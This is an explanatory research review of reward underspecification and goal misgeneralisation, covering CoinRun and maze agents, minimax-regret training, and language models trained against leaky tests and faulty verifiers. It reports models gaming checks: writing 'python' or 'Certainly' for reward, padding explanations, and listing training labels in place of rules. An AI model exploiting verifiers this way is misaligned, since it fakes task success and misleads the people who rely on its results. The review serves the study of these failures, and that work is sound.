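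The wording of the task description also affects the reward. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a model given the original descriptions often rewarded the robot before it had finished the task. An automatic search found wording that cut the false-positive rate to zero, for example by describing how an object looked. But that rate was measured on the same demonstrations that guided the search, three per task, so it could be higher on new behaviour.

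Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained reward models to take the instruction into account. Most robot datasets contain only successes, so a model can learn to give high scores regardless of the instruction. The researchers replaced each video's instruction with one that the robot had failed or only partly completed. They also cut videos short to show unfinished tasks.

The models scored progress from 1 to 5. Without these added failures, a small model's average error was 1.450 points. Changed instructions reduced it to 1.075, and shortened videos reduced it to 0.845. The test set contained failures made in the same way, which favours models trained on them. On a subset of robot trials scored by people, the added failures made almost no difference (0.797 without and 0.806 with them).

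Lee and colleagues also used different rewards to train a real robot arm on two tasks. For the strict check, a person judged success. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Place a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

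The reward gap for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, is 65 points on one task and 45 on the other, both too large to be explained by chance in the 20 trials. The gaps for RoboReward are much less certain, at 25 and 10 points, or five and two trials. False positives, where a reward model overrates bad attempts, are only part of the cause, because a model can also underrate good ones. The human reward was also either 1 for success or 0 for failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5.

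## How many training environments must tell the two goals apart

Every route in Room-to-Room was a shortest path, so an agent could earn its reward without following the described route. A coincidence like this can mislead an agent even when the reward is correct. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin, but the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level. "Collect the coin" and "go right" then earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) study what happens when the coin is moved. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent still acts competently in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

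In these cases the fault is in the training environments, whereas with an underspecified reward it is in the reward itself. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent exploiting a faulty reward scores highly on it, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the training reward once the environment changes. The blind maze agent can illustrate both faults. If it has swapped the meanings of "Right" and "Up", training on instructions with unequal numbers of the two words would correct it. If it always steps left and back before following the instruction, it earns full reward in any open maze, and only a stricter check would help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the coin as its example of misgeneralisation.

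The two faults look alike during training because the reward cannot separate the intended policy from its rival. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines two objectives as ambiguous if they have the same optimal policies in every training environment. If the policies that are optimal for the rival objective do badly in some other environment, a training method that guarantees only a capable agent with maximum training reward may produce an agent that fails there.

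### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dealt with the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

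An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the real coin less often than the invisible one, so the real coin must have had some influence on them.

Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels cut the failure rate by roughly two-thirds. Randomising its position in more levels reduced the rate further.

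Each level ends in a wall, so "go right" and "reach the wall" were both rival goals that fitted the training reward. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials in which it got that far, which matches "go right". But the same network also predicts future reward, and that prediction peaked just before the wall whether or not there was a coin, which matches "reach the wall".

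Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The agents then ran to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a larger region around the corner during training helped, but agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This is probably because running to the corner takes an agent most of the way to any cheese nearby, so those levels separate the two goals only weakly.

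### Yellow things or lines

In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way. The training reward doesn't determine which choice is correct, because the designer may have wanted the agent to reach yellow things or lines.

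In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out where this preference comes from. They noticed that the original set-up shrank the picture so much that lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. In a simpler maze without this flaw, they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents chose it and others chose the gem.

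How the agent receives colour largely explains this variation. A picture consists of red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. On a black background, an agent that finds the yellow line in the red channel cannot see a green line, while one that uses the green channel sees green and yellow lines as identical. Both channels work equally well in training, so which one an agent learns to use is a matter of chance. An agent's choice between red and green lines explained 56 percent of the variance in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so channel use accounts for much of the variation but not all of it.

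Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing a handful of training runs would probably miss such an agent.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape usually mattering more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. They trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not directly measure how much its preferences would change on retraining, although the many related training sequences partly make up for this.

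Most of their agents trained on one object and then on another, and goals from the earlier stage persisted. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value and adding up the values of an object's features. In a simplified version of their model, training raises the features of the rewarded object equally until they add up to 1:

1. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 0.5 each.
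2. A red plus sign then starts at 0.5, because it is red. Training on it adds 0.25 each to "red" and "plus", which brings the total to 1.
3. "Red" is now worth 0.75, "cross" 0.5 and "plus" 0.25. The red cross is worth 1.25 and the red plus only 1.

The agent would therefore still prefer the red cross, even though its latest training rewarded only the red plus. The full model also estimates how quickly agents learn each feature and how learning one feature affects another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

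### Why 1 percent is a weak signal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study how often training levels must separate the intended goal from a rival "proxy goal". A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of optimal on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount C. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment.

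Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of training levels, so α = 1 percent. The table compares three agents. An agent's regret on a level is the highest return any agent could get there minus its own return.

| Agent | Average training return | Largest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese | 1.00 | 0 |
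| Always runs to the corner | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Looks for the cheese, but fails 2% of the time on every level | 0.98 | 0.02 |

An agent that runs to the corner has a higher average return than one that looks for the cheese slightly clumsily, but its largest regret is far higher too. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90 percent of deployment levels, the corner-running agent's return falls to 0.10, while the clumsy agent still gets 0.98.

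Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the maximum. If α ≤ ε, that policy may be optimal for the proxy goal and fall short of the best deployment return by more than βC. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but does not give its probability. An exact optimiser would avoid the failure at any α above zero, but practical training is never exact.

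### Choosing levels by regret

The alternative is to let a second program, the adversary, choose the training levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent runs to the corner, the adversary picks levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the average regret rises from 0.01 to 1. The training objective, called minimax regret, is to make the agent's worst-case regret as small as possible.

The theorem for this objective is that any policy within ε of the minimum worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return on every mix of levels, whatever α and β are. This holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so a perfect policy would have zero regret on every level, which makes the minimum zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on its worst level, so its average regret over any mix of levels is also at most ε.

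The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The adversary can find the levels with the most regret. If it falls short of the maximum by some amount, the bound loosens by the same amount.
- Developers can train the agent in distinguishing levels, and the deployment levels belong to the set that the adversary chooses from.
- The reward is reliable in those levels.
- The agent can observe the level fully. Otherwise even the best policy may have some unavoidable regret, which can weaken the bound.

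The assumption of a reliable reward leaves out the main problem with underspecified rewards, which is that a shortcut can earn full reward on every level. Such a shortcut has zero measured regret everywhere, so the adversary cannot use regret to find levels that expose it.

Having the adversary choose the levels with the lowest return, instead of the highest regret, does not work because this favours unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the cheese maze, walls cut off the cheese in about 80 percent of the stored levels for most values of α, and the agents did badly even on ordinary levels. Choosing by regret avoids this because the best possible return on an unsolvable level is zero, so its regret is also zero.

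### Results in three grid environments

The experiments used small grid mazes with random walls and set α, the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, to 0 percent, 100 percent and values from 0.001 to 10 percent. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

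Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random sampling of levels with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay stores the sampled levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels to create similar ones. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls, for example, but could not move the cheese out of the corner.

Both methods need an estimate of regret, and the researchers tried two. One subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the best return it has ever had there. The other subtracts that average from the best possible return, which can be calculated exactly in a small maze but rarely elsewhere.

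| Environment | Ordinary sampling | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Pursues the proxy goal until α is about 10% | All generalise correctly at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Generalises correctly from about 1% | Some generalise correctly at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Pursues the proxy goal until α is about 10% | ACCEL succeeds at lower shares with exact regret, but does worse than ordinary sampling with estimated regret |

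At low α, agents did well on non-distinguishing levels and did well at the proxy goal on distinguishing levels, so their failures were not due to incompetence. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every α tested above zero.

The regret-based runs took almost twice as long, because the adversary needs extra play to estimate regret. But longer training with ordinary sampling does not fully close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, ordinary sampling gradually overcame the problem at α = 0.1 percent when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

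The regret-based methods failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find. At α = 0, there were no distinguishing levels to replay or copy. ACCEL could then succeed only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese to a random square, so in effect the designer must supply the missing variety through the editing rules.

Keys and Chests also showed that the estimate of regret can be too low. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 3, but the agent has never had more than 2 and now averages 2. The true regret is 1, but the estimate is zero, so the adversary discards the level. This error is most likely on the levels that matter, where chests are scarce and agents rarely get a high return by chance. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates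 fail to identify challenging levels. Their new estimate led to better results, especially in larger environments, but they designed it to improve training in general, and how far it would help with proxy goals is still unknown.

### From coins and cheese to instructions

The sufficient share of distinguishing environments ranges from well under 1 percent to about 10 percent, even among similar games, and depends on details that look minor. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to make the dish more conspicuous. With one copy of each, ordinary sampling was fairly robust even at small α. Ordinary sampling needed more counterexamples as the proxy became more conspicuous.

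The same percentage can also mean very different numbers of examples. Two percent of the CoinRun levels is 2,000, but 2 percent of the Room-to-Room training instructions would be about 280, and 2 percent of the 240 training mazes in the experiment with planted shortcuts would be about five. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated new levels throughout training, about 1.6 million in a run with ordinary sampling, so 10 percent of those is roughly 160,000.

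Each set of distinguishing levels also separates only some goals. Moving the coin separates "collect the coin" from "go right", but not from "collect anything yellow". Instructions add more goals to separate, since an agent could learn the wrong meaning for any word. Scenes in which "the mug" is not the most prominent object may teach a robot to attend to nouns without teaching it the difference between "left of" and "right of".

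Cases that distinguish the two goals can be easy to create when agents follow instructions. A developer who cannot rearrange a photographed building can still write a different instruction for the same scene. To find out how many such cases are enough, the developer would need to vary their share of the training environments and test the resulting agents on unseen instructions that conflict with the suspected shortcut. Each share would need several training runs, because the random seed alone can change which goal an agent learns.

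## Language models trained against a weaker and a stricter checker

In the coin and cheese experiments, the reward was correct and the flaw was in the training levels. With language models, developers can run the opposite test by changing only the verifier and keeping the model, the tasks and the amount of training the same. Several research groups did this in 2026 and found reward gaps ranging from about zero to more than 90 points.

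### Three tests or a hundred

The smallest gap comes from Zhang's experiment with "leaky" test suites, which let some wrong programs pass. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+ provides about 105 extra, automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small code-writing model, on 250 of the exercises, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps. Zhang scored both versions with the extra tests on 292 unseen exercises, 128 from MBPP and 164 from a similar collection.

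The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the reward gap on unseen exercises was only 0.20 points (90 percent confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to treat the weak tests as harmless on average if the upper bound on this gap was below 1.5 points, and it was 0.75. The gap also stayed within this margin for two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

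That margin was generous, since training raised scores on the unseen exercises by only about 2 points. A model could have lost most of that gain and still passed. Even the upper bound of 0.75 is consistent with losing about a third of the gain.

### Where the false passes fell

Before training, Zhang audited the exercises for leakiness, which took little compute. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and Zhang ran the original and extra tests on every program. An exercise's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests, out of those that pass the original tests. If 10 programs pass the original tests and 4 of those fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.4.

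This score predicted well which exercises would reward false passes, meaning programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. Its rank correlation with the share of false passes among an exercise's rewarded responses was 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. On the 77 exercises that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9 percent of rewarded responses were false passes, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173. About half of all false passes came from 18 exercises.

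A false pass can be a correct program, because the extra tests have faults too. In one exercise, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution that generated the expected answers has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have a wrong expected answer. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0 instead of 1. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false passes from the main model and confirmed 47.57 percent as wrong code. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 36.4 to 60.5 percent, because the errors cluster in particular exercises. Most of the rest came from faulty tests, invalid inputs, ambiguous instructions or time limits. An earlier version of the classification rules gave 68.84 percent, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as a fault in the tests.

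### Errors the models already made

False passes stayed at about 15 percent of the rewarded responses throughout training, but their share should have grown if the main model had been learning to exploit the weak tests. The model did have an opportunity to learn from them. In about 12 percent of the groups with at least one passing response, all the passing responses were false passes, so they received all the positive reinforcement.

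Zhang also examined 11 exercises on which the trained models kept producing a characteristic wrong output. In 9 of these (7 or 10 under other ways of combining the models), that output was at least as common among the untrained models' false passes as it was after training. The weak tests therefore seem to have selected errors that the models already made, and there is little sign that training created new ones.

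To check whether 400 steps was too short, Zhang trained fresh copies of the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps. The share of groups in which only false passes earned reward did not rise. This is good evidence that longer training does not raise the share for the DeepSeek model, but the Llama runs varied so much that Zhang would probably have missed a rise of four points.

Zhang preregistered the average comparison on unseen exercises, the audit's correlation with false passes, the contrast between leaky and clean training exercises, the main criteria for replication, and the 800-step test. The 47.57 percent figure and the comparison with untrained models were exploratory.

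One result hints at local damage from training on the weak tests. On the 47 unseen exercises that the audit marked as leaky, the main model did 1.60 points worse after this training. But five exercises accounted for 60 percent of that difference, and the DeepSeek model did 1.39 points better. Zhang limits the conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short exercises and short training runs.

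### Agents that repair software

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. Their agent reads a report of a problem in a real software project and writes a patch, and its reward depends on hidden tests. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models classified it as incorrect and a script showed that it broke existing behaviour. Even by this cautious rule, 26.1 percent of the distinct passing patches were wrong. One patch to the data library pandas passed every test but ignored an option that the user could set.

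Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 512 tasks, with and without 493 new tests covering 143 of them. The new tests lowered the training reward on those 143 tasks by 13 points. Re-scoring patches from the model trained without the new tests, this time with those tests included, lowered its reward by about as much. The two models were therefore behaving alike, and the reward fell because the stricter checker rejected more patches. Over three runs per version, the researchers found no detectable difference on unseen tasks. However, the new tests caught only a quarter of the known wrong patches, so both versions of the reward were still underspecified.

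Tests that reject correct patches had a clearer effect. Repairing or removing tasks with such tests raised scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks of unseen repairs, with the number and difficulty of the training tasks held equal.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, report that stronger tests do help. They found that a plausible wrong patch earned full reward on 5,351 of 17,861 software tasks, nearly a third. Strengthening the tests on such tasks lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's measured success in training but improved its results on unseen tasks. The disagreement may arise because they chose tasks where they already knew a wrong patch could pass. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the *Arctic-SWE* comparisons rest on single runs.

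### Errors that work on every question

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, measured much larger gaps by adding errors to a perfect verifier. They trained two models for up to 500 steps, always on new sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 further sums.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
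|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

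Egashira and colleagues report that random errors and wrongly rejected answers mostly slowed learning, and the model still ended near the accuracy of exact training. When the checker accepted near misses or "Certainly", accuracy rose but plateaued well below that level. Accepting "python" made accuracy collapse to almost nothing. The reward gaps for that error are 85.0 and 91.5 points.

Under the near-miss rule, the verifier was accepting almost every response by about step 50, so most groups gave no gradient.

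A model that has plateaued may still be able to solve the problems, but less reliably. Given 16 attempts at each question, Qwen solved 90.0 percent of questions at least once after training with the "Certainly" error, compared with 91.0 percent after exact training. The gap was larger for OLMo, which solved 82.6 percent compared with 96.2 percent.

### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

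"Certainly" and "python" each earned full reward on any question. "Certainly" usually came before ordinary working, most of it correct, while in responses with "python" the models wrote some code and then made up its output. Training reinforces the whole response, so it reinforced the working along with "Certainly" and the invented output along with "python".

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a phrase's conditional advantage. They take all the responses that contain the phrase and average the advantages that an exact verifier would have given them. A positive value means that responses with the phrase are right more often than other responses to the same question. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted a different three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

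| Accepted phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases associated with correct answers led to a plateau. Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear before the model could exploit them. The phrase "Reason step by" came from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

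A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers can even do more damage. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted wrong answers by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided error trained the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

The same errors did much less harm when they were intermittent. When the verifier wrongly rewarded "python" only 80 percent of the time, learning was slow but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50 percent, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with the exact verifier. One reason is that correct answers still received a reward of 1, while wrong answers containing "python" now averaged 0.8 or 0.5 instead of 1.

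Using the exact verifier for one step in ten was also enough to lift most of the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for every second step. The models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers.

A larger model, OLMo3-32B, showed the same three outcomes. However, an instruction-tuned version of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that error did not harm it.

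### Explanations padded with irrelevant facts

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried verifiers closer to those developers use when no exact check exists. In their task, a list of rules allows or blocks an action by a software agent, based on ten facts such as the user's role and the destination of the data. The model must explain the decision by citing the facts that determined it. There are only 124,416 combinations of facts, so a program can work out exactly which facts determined each decision.

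The exact reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. Precision P is the share of cited facts that matter, and recall R is the share of the necessary facts that the explanation cites. A looser verifier, the sufficiency check, tests only whether the cited facts are enough to settle the decision. It does not penalise irrelevant facts, so an explanation that cites every fact gets full marks. Late in training, one response cited eight facts, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so the exact reward was 0.55, but the sufficiency check gave it 1.

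Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps against each of seven degraded verifiers, while the exact verifier scored every response without affecting training. They tested the resulting models on 96 cases from rule lists not used in training. The model scored 0.731 on these cases before reinforcement learning. Where the table shows two scores, they come from separate runs.

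| Verifier used in training | Fault | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant facts | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant facts | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Misreads each fact with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Outdated | One rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
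| Coarse | Confuses similar facts | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Reads the explanation imperfectly | 0.865 |

The first of the two models trained against the sufficiency check scored 0.940 on the unseen cases under that check but 0.667 under the exact check, an acceptance gap of 27 points. The two models' reward gaps, measured against the average of the models trained with the exact check, were 20 and 23 points. Both models performed worse after reinforcement learning than before it.

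The outcome-only verifier did damage in a different way. The model almost always stated the right decision from the start, so rewards were equal in 137 of the 150 steps, and those steps provided no training signal. The outdated verifier was harmless even though its scores were far too low. It still ranked the explanations in nearly the right order, which matters more than the level of the scores when training compares responses within a group.

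The size of the damage did not replicate. In ten further comparisons with different software and training settings, some using a second model, the sufficiency check overrated its models by 14 to 24 points, but the reward gap was only 2 to 10 points. None of the several explanations tested, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, accounted for the difference. The second model, Phi-3.5-mini, had a reward gap of 1.7 points, which rose to 8.7 with longer supervised training beforehand. This may mean a model must be fairly competent to exploit the check, but each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

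Arunkumar and colleagues also tested some of the original models on five real, published access policies, and the padding carried over. The model trained on the sufficiency check had a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its combined score was 0.779, higher than the 0.740 and 0.745 of the exactly trained models, though the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers argue that the combined score hid the damage from padding. But the model's precision had been 0.701 before reinforcement learning, so the padding did no measurable harm on these policies.

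### How a large acceptance gap can leave almost no reward gap

The reward gap depends on how much the model would have learned if the wrongly accepted outputs had failed, which is sometimes very little. Zhang looked at exercises where every passing program in the audit was a false pass. Among groups in which some but not all responses earned reward, only 14.9 percent contained a program that also passed the extra tests. In the other groups, the stricter tests would usually have rejected every program, so the model would not have learned from the false passes but would have had no gradient to learn from either.

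How much the model has left to learn also matters. Exact training raised Qwen's accuracy on the sums by 65 points, so stopping early on a plateau forfeited much of that gain. In Zhang's experiment, training added only about 2 points, so the weak tests could have produced a large reward gap only by making the model worse than it was at the start.

A shortcut does more damage if it works on many tasks. A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise rarely works on another. In the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. "Certainly" and "cite every fact" work on every task, like the shared hack in the earlier calculation, which could spread from a very small share. Gupta and Joshi add that errors tied to particular inputs, which a model cannot learn to trigger, erode accuracy slowly or stay bounded. None of these experiments varied only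 the number of tasks sharing a shortcut, so the evidence comes from comparing different studies.

A model also has to find a shortcut before it can learn to use it. In another test by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any response within a certain length range. Most versions of this error only delayed learning, because the models had trouble reliably producing responses of the right length. The error did more harm when the range was near 300, close to the usual length of the models' responses.

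There is less evidence about the effect of training length. The models learned to exploit the near-miss rule within 50 steps, but false passes on the programming exercises had not become more common after 800 steps. When Arunkumar and colleagues doubled one training run of Phi-3.5-mini to 300 steps, the model cited more irrelevant facts, but the reward gap stayed at about zero. More training does not seem to make every shortcut more common, though all these runs were short and most of the models were small.

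### Testing a verifier before training

Ray used fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many awkward inputs to see where it fails. Ray generated many kinds of wrong responses and gave them to a deliberately buggy version and a stricter version of each verifier. The buggy verifiers accepted 83 percent of wrong maths answers, 87 percent of wrong tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56 percent of wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none of these.

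Adding checks one at a time shows which ones matter. For maths, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 83 to 23 percent. Checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced the share to zero. For tool calls, checking the values in the request as well as its format helped most.

Ray also trained a very simple learner that only chose among prewritten response templates. With the buggy maths verifier, it earned an average reward of 0.97, although only 17 percent of its responses were correct. With the strict verifier, 91 percent were correct. A search through the templates found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials. These results show how quickly reward feedback can lead to a bug. However, Ray had planted the bugs and written the templates, and the training involved no language model.

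Fuzzing also shows that a stricter checker can leave more responses unread. Math-verify, an open-source checker, accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray counted as wrong. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a properly marked final answer. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of them, but it could read only 76 percent of all responses, compared with 90 percent for math-verify.

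Another method, from *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), needs no second verifier. It takes an answer known to be correct and changes its meaning, for example by turning 1/2 into −1/2. If the verifier still accepts the answer, that is certainly a false positive. The method finds false negatives by rewriting the answer without changing its meaning, for example as 0.5, and checking whether the verifier rejects it.

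To predict the effect on training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured a verifier's selection error, s, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. Ties count as half, so the outcome-only verifier scored 0.504, about chance, and the sufficiency check scored 0.208. In their original experiments, the damage was roughly β × s × u, where u is the share of training steps with unequal rewards. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. The formula failed to predict the size of the damage. In the first replication, it predicted a loss of 31 points from the sufficiency check, but the actual loss was 8. Overrating still did more damage than underrating for the same selection error, though how much more was very uncertain.

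Language models can help find false passes, but perhaps not those made by stronger models. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to compare genuine solutions with false passes by reading the programs without running them. It rated the genuine solution higher about 89 percent of the time when the false pass came from one of the small trained models, but only 62 percent of the time for programs it had written itself. Another company's model did no better on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs, so the errors in them may be harder to spot, rather than DeepSeek-V4-Pro being biased towards its own work.

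Audits also go out of date as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one. An audit based on a few samples can also miss problems from the start. The responses Zhang collected during training included false passes on 74 exercises that the original audit, with 16 programs per exercise, had marked as clean.

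## Finished systems tested with changed instructions and renamed tasks

Comparing verifiers requires control over training, which outsiders rarely have. They can still change the instruction given to a finished system, or the names in its task, and check whether the output changes as it should. Such a test shows how much the system relies on the instruction, but not why, because an underspecified reward, one-sided training data and the design of the network can all produce the same behaviour.

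### Rules and lists of trains

Helff and colleagues gave language models 1,000 logic puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to give a short rule that explains the labels. In a minimal example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A correct rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The shortcut is to answer that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound, which repeats the labels without explaining them.

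The usual verifier applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks the resulting labels, so it accepts both answers. Helff and colleagues add a stricter check that renames every train and car but keeps their colours and other properties. If train0 becomes t1, the red-car rule still labels it eastbound, but the list fails because it contains only the old names. An answer that passes the usual check but fails the stricter one counts as a shortcut. The test needs only one answer per puzzle and no access to the model's weights or reasoning.

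Some answers are worded as rules but only list individual trains. GPT-5 once answered that a train is eastbound if it has the car named car0_1 or any of several other named cars. Each car belongs to a single train, so naming the cars amounts to listing the trains. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may push models to conceal the shortcut, but the puzzle requires a rule, and the model may just have put its list into that form.

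Renaming exposes only answers that depend on names. A model could also identify each eastbound train by its combination of colours and lengths, and that answer would pass both checks.

### Which models listed the trains

The table gives the number of shortcuts in each tier of 250 puzzles. The last column gives the percentage of hard puzzles that the model solved under the renamed check. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

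| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
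| Eight models without verifier training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 14 |

On the hard puzzles, the usual check would have accepted about 77 percent of GPT-5 nano's answers, while the renamed check accepted 3 percent, an acceptance gap of 74 points. The gap was 24 points for GPT-5 mini at high effort and less than one point for GPT-5. The 500 shortcuts were concentrated in the two harder tiers, and GPT-5 nano produced 368 of them.

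Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained by reinforcement learning against a verifier. Every model that listed the trains belongs to that group, but so do OLMo-3 7B and 32B, which never listed them, and GPT-5 mini, which did not list them at low effort. The grouping of OpenAI's closed models also rests on a presumption about how the company trained them.

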